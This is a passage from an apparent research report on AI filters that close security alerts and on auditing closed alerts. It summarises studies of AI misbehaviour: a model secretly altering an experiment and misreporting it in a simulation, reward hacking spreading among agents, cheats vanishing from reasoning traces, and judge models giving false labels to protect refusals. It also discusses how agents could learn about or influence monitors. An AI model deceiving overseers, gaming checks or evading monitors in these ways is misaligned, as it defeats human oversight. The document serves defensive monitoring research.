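| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Two rounds of supervised training | 13% | 2% | 89% |

All six runs made the model close more attack alerts of both kinds, but only five to ten percentage points more of the false positives. A second round of supervised training worked much better. It cut wrongful closures on the unfamiliar attacks by about two thirds and still closed the same share of false positives.

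Canale suggests that the model learned the incentive in the reward, and that unfamiliar attacks suffered most because the model considered them least likely to be real. Testing this hypothesis would require the model's own estimate of p, which can't be inferred from its constant stated confidence of 0.9.

Raising the penalty to 5 gave mixed results. Two runs closed 43% and 70% of the held-out-type alerts, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. One reason is that the training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same alert and then rescales the differences. Suppose half the answers to an attack alert close it and half ask for review. After rescaling, closures score −1 and reviews +1, whether the penalty was 1 or 5. A wrongful closure then counts no more than a correct one, so within such groups training favours closing whenever p is below 0.5. Raising the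 penalty might therefore not produce a safer model, even if the calculated threshold is safer.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make the model close more alerts. When Canale trained the model on all the attack types, it still closed 27% of attack alerts after supervised training, and a single run of reinforcement learning reduced this to 16%. In the complete pipeline, reinforcement learning cut the number of attacks the model lost from 15 to four, while a second round of supervised training instead cut it to zero. In each reinforcement learning run, the model learned from only 18 to 39 of 320 groups of answers, because all the answers within each of the other groups earned the same reward. Canale concludes that supervised training, with its length chosen on separate data, is the safer method.

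Nothing in these runs suggests a hidden goal. The reward favored closing alerts, so the filter closed more of them. An attacker using an unfamiliar method would still benefit, even without knowing how the developer had trained the filter.

### What a scheming model would need

To get alerts about its behavior closed, a scheming agent would need a goal that the alerts threaten, some knowledge of how the filter decides, and a way to influence the verdict, such as text that the filter reads. If the agent and the filter share weights or values, the agent may not need to send anything, because the filter may already be inclined to excuse what the agent does.

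The clearest evidence of motive comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory. The project leader had overruled the objection of the model being tested to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Most models sometimes interfered without permission but told the team.

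Gemini's behaviour within the simulation meets the definition of scheming, since the model pursued its own aim and hid this from the people in charge. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, it reported that the job had completed successfully and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions before release. A dismissal stage that relied on the agent's status report would not have detected the change.

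But Lynch and colleagues were searching for scenarios that produce such failures, and they refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. So the rates don't measure how often any model would do this in deployment. Gemini also targeted an experiment rather than a filter, and in 12 of its 20 runs it wrote that the situation might be a test.

Developers, however, report little evidence that watched models act as adversaries. When Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote of models that pursue their own goals, "We don't currently see this in practice". It tuned the classifier for overeager agents and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had examples of. Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this newer model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to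 game its grading during training.

This evidence suggests that current models rarely attack their monitors, but it doesn't rule out such attacks. If a model does nothing wrong in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, and the model's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from zero to about 7%.

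Because scheming is rare, developers also lack real cases for measuring how a filter would treat an agent that chose its actions with the filter in mind.

### What an agent can learn about the filter

An agent could learn a lot about auto mode's classifier. Anthropic has published how it works, and Claude Code can print its default rules. Each refusal also comes with a reason, which helps a well-meaning agent correct itself but would be just as useful to a scheming agent, at least until the limit on refusals stopped the session.

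Agents change their behaviour when they learn how their work will be judged. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. With no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did.

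Verdicts on other agents' work mattered even more. When agents worked in teams with a shared record, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If agents can see each other's results, a filter that wrongly closes one alert may therefore cause more violations. Reversing the decision later undoes only part of the damage. In another experiment, a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

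Even an accurate filter did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. They had learned a method that worked, whether or not the reviewer approved it. To prevent copying, a developer would also have to hide rejected work from other agents.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and many cited the earlier acceptance as their reason, so none of this is evidence of scheming. Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid's results concern pressure from rewards and teammates, which could lead many agents to take the same forbidden shortcut even if none of them had a goal of its own.

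### Channels from the agent to the filter

Auto mode limits what an agent can tell its classifier by removing the agent's messages. Anthropic had to guard delegation separately, because Claude Code can hand part of a task to a second agent and write its instructions. The classifier watching the second agent would treat those instructions as the user's wishes, so anything the first agent asked for would look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare the request with what the user wanted. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but it can then only add a warning.

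Some other monitors read the model's written reasoning, where the model may openly describe a shortcut it is about to take. This evidence can disappear during training even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

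During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features track cheating accurately, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A filter that closed alerts whenever the reasoning looked innocent would have missed about four times as many cheats at the end as at the start.

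The penalty seems to have caused the change, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without it. The experiment was small and not part of any production model. This is again evidence of training pressure. The model was penalized for writing about shortcuts and did so less often, which could happen without any plan to deceive.

The finding supports Anthropic's decision to judge the agent by what it does rather than what it writes. Anthropic describes monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A model that hides its reasoning can still trigger a rule about actions, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning. A dismissal stage could let the agent's reasoning, like any other text from a suspect, keep an alert open but never close one.

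### Judges that protect what they value

A filter may also side with an agent that has never tried to influence it. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge, from records of an AI agent at work, whether the agent had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 records, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused on ethical grounds either to help cause distress to AI systems or to help run a surveillance programme. The correct label was therefore "non-compliant", even if the refusal was justified.

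The researchers then varied what they told the judges about how the labels would be used. In the main version, developers would use "non-compliant" records to train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, developers would train against "compliant" records, so the correct label protected the refusal. The table gives the share of 90 answers in which two of Anthropic's models wrongly chose "compliant".

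| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label trains the refusal away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Correct label protects the refusal | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Correct label trains it away, with a stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Correct label trains it away, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The records and the correct labels were the same in the first two rows, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Some judges acknowledged in their reasoning that the agent had refused, then chose the false label to protect the refusal. Some of Opus 4.8's answers described the label as affecting future versions of Opus 4.8.

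A stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the false labels, partly because some judges stopped answering. Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, and about six of the 22 labels it gave were wrong. Declining to answer is much safer than giving a false label, as long as the system keeps the alert open when a verdict is missing.

The pattern also appeared in a second experiment with a longer task, in which the judging model ran a whole test of another agent, wrote a report and then labelled the agent's behaviour. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, none of the 30 runs ended with a wrong label. In one of Opus 4.6's wrong runs, the written report described the refusal accurately and only the label was false, so software that reads only the label would have passed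 the error along.

These judges come closer to scheming than anything in Canale's or Vaid's experiments, because they knowingly gave a false verdict to serve a goal of their own. But many openly explained why in their reasoning. The researchers had also given them an unusual incentive by telling them that an honest answer would train away behaviour they approved of. A filter that sorts ordinary security alerts has no such incentive to protect a thief. The greater risk is that an agent breaks its instructions for a reason the filter approves of, as in the sabotage at the fictional laboratory. Lynch and colleagues warn of this combination but did not test the two together.

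### Do models favour their own work?

Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 82.2% of the time when it judged records of its own model's behaviour. Opus 4.7 was wrong almost equally often, at 83.3%, when it judged an agent that ran on a different model. Shared values therefore explain these errors better than favouritism towards a model with the same weights.

Judges from other companies made far fewer errors in the same test, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This could be because Claude models favour other Claude models, or because they care more about these particular refusals. Researchers can't separate these explanations with this experiment, because every record showed a Claude model and the subjects were chosen from those that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. To separate them, testers would have to show the judges identical behaviour under different models'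 names and include cases that other companies' models care about.

Vaid's agents did not favor their own work. All 84 copied a cheat that appeared to be a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. This is only weak evidence that a filter would treat its own model's actions like any other model's, because copying a cheat is different from judging one.

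The question matters in practice because developers often monitor a model with a closely related one. When Anthropic described auto mode, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the judges that Lynch and colleagues tested. In auto mode, the classifier isn't told that its verdicts will shape future models, and a judge's bias over political surveillance may have no bearing on whether it lets an agent delete a database. But a low error rate on overeager actions doesn't show that the classifier would be neutral when it shares the agent's objection to an instruction.

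### A weaker model as the monitor

One common response to possible scheming is trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that developers think is unlikely to scheme watches a stronger one. Research on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, has found that the weaker monitor can miss harm that the stronger model has disguised. Monitoring can also fail through gaps in coverage. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported finding several such gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

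In the judging experiment, Sonnet 4.6 gave false labels at nearly the same rate as Mythos Preview, a stronger model. On these records, using a judge from a different company made much more difference than using a weaker Claude model. A model can be too weak to plan a deception and still be biased in the agent's favour, so developers have to test for neutrality separately.

A developer could therefore require two filters from different companies to agree before an alert closes. In the worked example, a single filter keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones open. Adding an equally good filter that errs independently would keep 99% of the real alerts and just under 10% of the false ones open. The developer would then need about 52 analysts instead of 27 to read the open alerts. If the first filter closed all the agent's alerts to protect the agent, the second would still keep 90% of the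 real ones open. That protection shrinks if both filters wrongly close alerts about the same conduct, and even GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than the agent, gave the false label in 11.1% of its answers.

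## Whether checks on closed alerts can reveal targeted losses

A second filter, like a closing policy, reduces wrong closures but doesn't eliminate them, so supporters of all three views rely on finding the rest afterwards. Whether a model or human analysts close alerts, the team needs to know when k, the share of real alerts that stay open, has fallen.

### What a random sample can find

The simplest check is to have an auditor reread a random sample of closed alerts. If n closures are wrong and the auditor rereads a share s of all closures, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong closure is

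1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose three of 10,000 closures are wrong. A random 1% sample, or 100 alerts, contains at least one of the three about 3% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor has to reread about 63% of the closures. That takes more than 500 hours at five minutes each, so the filter saves little work.

The auditor also has to recognise the error. If auditors recognise a share d of the wrong closures they read, s × d replaces s in the formula. Bono's phishing trial planted malicious emails with a false "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who didn't see the verdict caught 83% of these emails, and at that rate the auditor would need to reread 76% of the closures. Analysts who saw the verdict caught 54%, and at that rate rereading every closure gives only a 90% chance of finding at least one of the three. An auditor who reads only closed alerts knows that the filter marked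 them all harmless, so the team has to mix in some alerts that the filter left open to hide the verdict.

An audit that finds no wrong closures is weak evidence that the filter works. In the worked example, a 1% sample is about 475 alerts a day, enough work for five people. Even if none of them was wrongly closed, the true rate of wrong closures could still be as high as 0.6%, or 300 a day, which is more than the company's 100 harmful actions a day. At the security operations centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 was real. If a filter closed every real alert there, 95% of samples this size would still contain no wrong closures.

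Samples become more useful when a team adds them up over time. With ordinary attackers, a month of 1% samples in the worked example would contain about three wrong closures. If one adversary were behind all the attacks and had cut k to 30%, the samples would contain about 20, revealing a change that doesn't show in the daily count of closures. If that adversary were behind only a tenth of the attacks, the monthly figure would be between four and five, and the increase could easily be chance. But the filter would wrongly close about 200 of that adversary's alerts in the month, and the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one. An auditor who recognised it could then search for others from the same source. Random audits are therefore a reasonable defence against someone who needs many closures, but they would probably miss someone who needs only three.

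### Sampling by risk and by harm

Auditors can improve their chances of finding wrongly closed alerts by checking where errors are most likely. Suppose the filter closes 10,000 alerts, three of them wrongly, and the auditor can reread 100. The table compares three ways to choose those 100. It covers the case where all three errors are among the 1,000 closures with the highest risk scores, and the case where an adversary has kept all three out of that group.

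| How the auditor chooses 100 closures | Chance of including an error, errors have high scores | Chance of including an error, errors have low scores |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 3% | 3% |
| All from the 1,000 with the highest scores | 27% | 0% |
| 50 from the top 1,000 and 50 from the rest | 14% | 1.7% |

Sampling by risk makes the audit nine times as likely to include an ordinary error, but it cannot catch an adversary who keeps the risk score low. Splitting the sample gives some chance of catching both, but a 1.7% chance of catching the adversary would do little to deter an attack.

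Potential harm is harder to disguise than risk, as long as the company's own systems determine what an alert concerns. If 200 of the 10,000 closures involve customer records, an auditor can reread all 200 in about 17 hours. An intruder who wants those records can make the access look routine, but can't easily make it look like access to something else. This check protects only the assets on the company's list, and an intruder may be content with an asset that isn't on it.

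### Seeded tests in airport screening

In a seeded test, the team inserts known bad cases into the stream and counts how many aren't dismissed. Since the team knows the right answer, the test doesn't depend on an auditor recognising an error. The team also gets bad cases much faster than by waiting for them to occur. In the worked example, an auditor would have to investigate about 53,000 of the detector's alerts to find 100 real ones. With 100 seeded cases, the team can measure a k of 90% to within about six percentage points.

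The longest-established version is threat image projection, which is used at airports. The X-ray system occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. It also records each hit and miss. The added images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and real bombs are extremely rare.

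In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 seeded images and 728 officers. The system had added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. To check whether officers' scores on these images were valid, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which hired testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

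Officers with higher hit rates on seeded images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in seeded hit rate. But officers overall found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than on seeded images. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who detects 90% of seeds should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. Seeds are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or for spotting a decline, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

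Some seeds are easy because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, officers judged 34% of a sample of seeded images to have visible flaws or show an unlikely scene. The same researchers' *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) measured the effect on detection with 83 officers and 600 images. About one image in six showed a threat at an odd angle to its surroundings, and officers missed these images about 6.5 percentage points less often. Without that flaw, the airport's overall miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. If the airport in the covert tests was similar, artificial-looking images explain only a small part of the gap there.

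Familiarity with the seeded images may also raise scores. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the seeded hit rate rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether officers had improved or had come to know the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. As more officers approached a perfect score, the scores also distinguished less reliably between officers. In the first half-year, 93 seeds per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By the last half-year, the same reliability required 189 seeds per officer.

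A language model won't tire of seeing the same images, but its score will still be inflated if a developer keeps adjusting the filter until it handles the same seeded test cases correctly. The model may also recognise a seeded case as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during deployment and adversarial audits. For its internal monitoring of agents, OpenAI similarly combines tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks with audits of current traffic.

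A more basic limit is that seeds test only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include. If the seeds in the worked example carry no cover stories, about 90% of them will survive even if an adversary with a good cover story gets 70% of its own alerts closed. Canale's pipeline, which detected 88% of familiar attack types and 17% of held-out ones, would also have scored well on seeds of familiar types.

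A team can also seed the audit itself. If it adds 50 known attacks to the closed alerts and the auditor recognises 30, d is about 60%, and the team can use that figure to correct its estimate of wrong closures. This is closer to the airport's use of seeds, which tests the people who look at the pictures.

### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

To test whether a filter handles attacks its developer didn't anticipate, someone else has to write the artificial attacks. Apollo Research did this in a two-week pilot test of auto mode, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered general failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations, and kept a separate set for testing the improved classifier.

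Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. Some of that fall may come from the shared attacks, which Anthropic could study.

A rough calculation suggests that the improvement on the unseen set was nearly as large. If the old version missed 12% of that set too, it missed 120 of every 1,000 attacks. The new version caught about half of the earlier misses and lost about 2% of the earlier catches, so it would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses, or 7.8%. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the changes work on new attacks, not only on the examples Apollo supplied.

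In the same calculation, 18 of the 78 remaining misses would be attacks that the previous version caught. An attacker using one of those methods would benefit from the update, even though the filter had improved overall. An average doesn't show these reversals, so developers can see them only if they keep the result for each attack and compare versions case by case.

Apollo wrote both sets, so the unseen attacks may resemble the shared ones more than another attacker's would. The attacks were also designed to find failures, and Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) adds that such tests are hard to score because it is unclear when the monitor should step in. An agent may write a harmful change in one action and publish it ten actions later. A monitor that blocks only the publishing still prevents the harm, but a test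 that scores the writing will record a miss.

Apollo plans to run such campaigns periodically, for example when a developer releases a new version of a monitor. A single test goes out of date as soon as either the monitor or the model it monitors changes, and developers update the two on different schedules.

### What U.S. Bank's samples showed

Banks have long checked what they chose not to investigate. American law requires them to look for signs of money laundering and to file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect a transaction. Software raises alerts, and investigators decide which ones justify a report. In below-threshold testing, investigators also examine a sample of transactions that fell just short of the threshold for review. If many of those lead to reports, the threshold is too high.

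U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran such tests from at least 2007. In 2018 its parent company accepted a *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that describes what happened to the results. The bank had set its main monitoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, however many transactions looked suspicious. It reduced that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also ran 22 rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and the bank acknowledged in internal documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits.

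The samples showed that the caps were hiding reportable activity. By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items just outside the threshold that year, and 17 of them (36%) had led to reports. The memo giving this result to the chief compliance officer listed the figure as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests said that 30% to 80% of sampled alerts had led to reports over the previous year, depending on the rule. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, gives the average as 50%.

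Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had no one to investigate the extra alerts, so in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. The employee who wrote the minutes gave a false reason, that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be investigated anyway. In the small sample analyzed to support this claim, fewer than half had done so. The employee left out the real reason partly because the bank's regulator could ask to read the minutes.

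The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with wider rules. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. The company agreed to a $528 million penalty, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank agreed to pay FinCEN a further $70 million.

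About 9% of the extra alerts led to reports, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier samples. One likely reason is that the earlier samples came from just under the threshold, where suspicious activity should be most common, while the later review went further down and added new rules. Below-threshold samples can show that a threshold is wrong, but they overstate how much suspicious activity lies beneath it. Neither figure counts proven crimes, because a report records only a suspicion.

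FinCEN also describes another form of suppression. Once an account had raised an alert, the bank's rules could not raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was and whether or not the first alert had led to a report. In 2013, a limited review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Sampling from just below the threshold would have missed these alerts because they could have been well above it.

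A team using a language model could copy the method by rereading closures that barely met the closing policy, such as alerts with a risk slightly under 0.9 in Canale's design. This would help find badly placed limits, but it is less likely to find a deception, because a persuasive cover story can produce a confident "benign" verdict far from the limit.

U.S. Bank's tests produced useful evidence for years, but managers ended them because they couldn't afford to act on the results. An audit of a dismissal stage can fail in the same way if the people responsible for the filter's savings also decide whether the audit continues. A team can guard against this by agreeing in advance on the error rate that will force a change, and by sending the results to someone outside the team. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its validation. He asked a colleague to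 look it over and confirm that he had, but told him this would not count as validation.

### Why review has to be unpredictable

If an adversary can work out which alerts people will review, the adversary can choose an attack that raises a different kind. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, analysed this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender has a fixed budget for investigations and chooses the order in which to review types of alert. The attacker learns the defender's policy, though not the outcome of any random choice within it, and picks the attack with the highest expected gain:

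expected gain = (1 − chance of detection) × value of the attack − cost of the attack

A simpler example than the paper's shows why reviewing alerts in a fixed order is a mistake. Each day brings one type A alert and one type B alert, and the team can review only one of them. An undetected attack does 3 units of harm if it raises a type A alert and 1 unit if it raises a type B alert. The attacker can choose either type and wants to do as much harm as possible. If the team reviews type A with probability p and type B otherwise, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) from a type A attack and p from a type B attack.

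| Review policy | Expected harm from type A | Expected harm from type B | Harm if the attacker chooses best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always review A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always review B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Review each half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Review A with probability 0.75, B with 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the team always reviews the more serious type, A, it never checks type B, and the expected loss is 1. Reviewing A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25 makes both types equally unattractive to the attacker and lowers the expected loss to 0.75. The probabilities have to reflect the harm each type can do, because choosing by coin toss is worse than always reviewing A. The attacker gains nothing from knowing the probabilities, as long as nobody can predict which alert the team will review on a given day.

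This assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they review. If they recognise only a share d, the best probability of reviewing type A is (2 + d) / (4d), which reaches 1 when d is two thirds. If d is lower, randomising does not help and the team should always review type A, because a type A attack would still do more expected harm under constant review than a type B attack would with no review.

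Real queues have many types of alert, and the number of possible orders grows so fast that finding the best mixture of them is computationally hard. Laszka and colleagues developed a faster approximate method, which took under 17 seconds on average with seven types of alert and seven possible attacks, while the exact calculation took more than nine minutes. They also tested it on alerts about staff who opened patients' records at a large hospital, such as employees who shared a surname with the patient. Five weekdays had produced 863,989 alerts, but the researchers used only three departments and 12 patients so that they could also calculate the exact answer, and the approximate policies came very close to it. The researchers didn't compare the approximate or exact policies with a fixed order, so the study doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by randomising.

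Schlenker, Xu and colleagues developed a similar model in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, in consultation with experts at the United States Air Force. They point out that if a team inspects only alerts about its most valuable systems, an attacker who learns this can operate on the others indefinitely. Auditing only closures that could do great harm has the same weakness. Their model randomly assigns alerts to analysts who differ in speed and skill, so an attacker can't count on a particular type of alert going to someone who handles it badly.

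Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticizes the 2017 model for requiring the defender to finish every alert of a higher-priority type before starting the next type, and to fix the order before seeing how many alerts have arrived. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) allows for several potential violators, some of whom may decide not to act if detection is likely enough. Such deterrence could work on employees, who have jobs to lose, but a foreign criminal group has less to fear from a failed attempt.

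Auditors should sample closed alerts at random, after the closures, and give every type of alert some chance of selection. Rereading every hundredth closed alert gives the same coverage as a 1% random sample, but anyone who can influence the order of alerts could keep chosen ones from being reread. If the alerts concern an AI agent, the agent also shouldn't be able to see which of its past actions the auditors selected.

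### The records a dismissal must leave

An auditor can draw a fair sample only from a complete list of closed alerts, including those that exceptions and blanket rules closed without any model or person looking at them. For auto mode, the list would contain every flag that the second stage overruled. To sample by risk or harm, the auditor also needs to know the system or data involved in each alert and its score at the time of closure, since a score recalculated later may differ.

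Each entry needs to include the evidence exactly as the filter received it. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether the filter misjudged the evidence or never saw the part that mattered. Canale has the model return its verdict, its confidence, and the identifiers of the events it relied on, so a reader can check the reasoning against those log entries. The record should also separate text the suspect could have written from what the company's systems observed, so an auditor can form a first opinion without reading a cover story that may have misled the filter.

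The entry should also state which version of the model, instructions and closing policy was used to close the alert. If an audit finds a bad version, the team can then find everything else it closed. Entries about the same person, device or agent need a shared case number. Without one, nobody can tell whether the whole case was lost or a related alert stayed open. For seeded tests, the team has to store the list of seeds somewhere the filter can't read.

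Auditors need to know why an alert was closed as much as they need the verdict. In April 2011 U.S. Bank's software raised an alert on cash withdrawals from an account associated with Scott Tucker's brother. Tucker's lending business was moving money through the bank, and he was later convicted of money laundering. An analyst sent questions to the branch but had no substantive answer as a 30-day deadline approached, and closed the alert without filing a report. A relationship manager replied shortly afterwards but didn't explain the withdrawals. If a system marks such closures as "question unanswered", an auditor can select them all. The same label would fit alerts that a model closes after a search finds nothing.

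Decisions about the filter need records too. U.S. Bank kept no minutes of the meetings at which staff reduced the main tool's quota, and it had no written procedure for choosing which wire-transfer alerts to investigate until its regulator asked in April 2014. The bank could do its later review only because it still had six months of old transactions to run new rules over. A security team that keeps its alerts but deletes the underlying logs after 30 days could not run new rules over the first month of an intrusion it discovers in the third.

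Finally, neither the filter nor anyone it monitors should be able to change these records. An intruder with an administrator's account, or an agent with permission to edit log files, could otherwise remove a wrong closure from the list before the auditor draws the sample. Copying each entry to a separate append-only log as soon as the alert is closed would prevent this.
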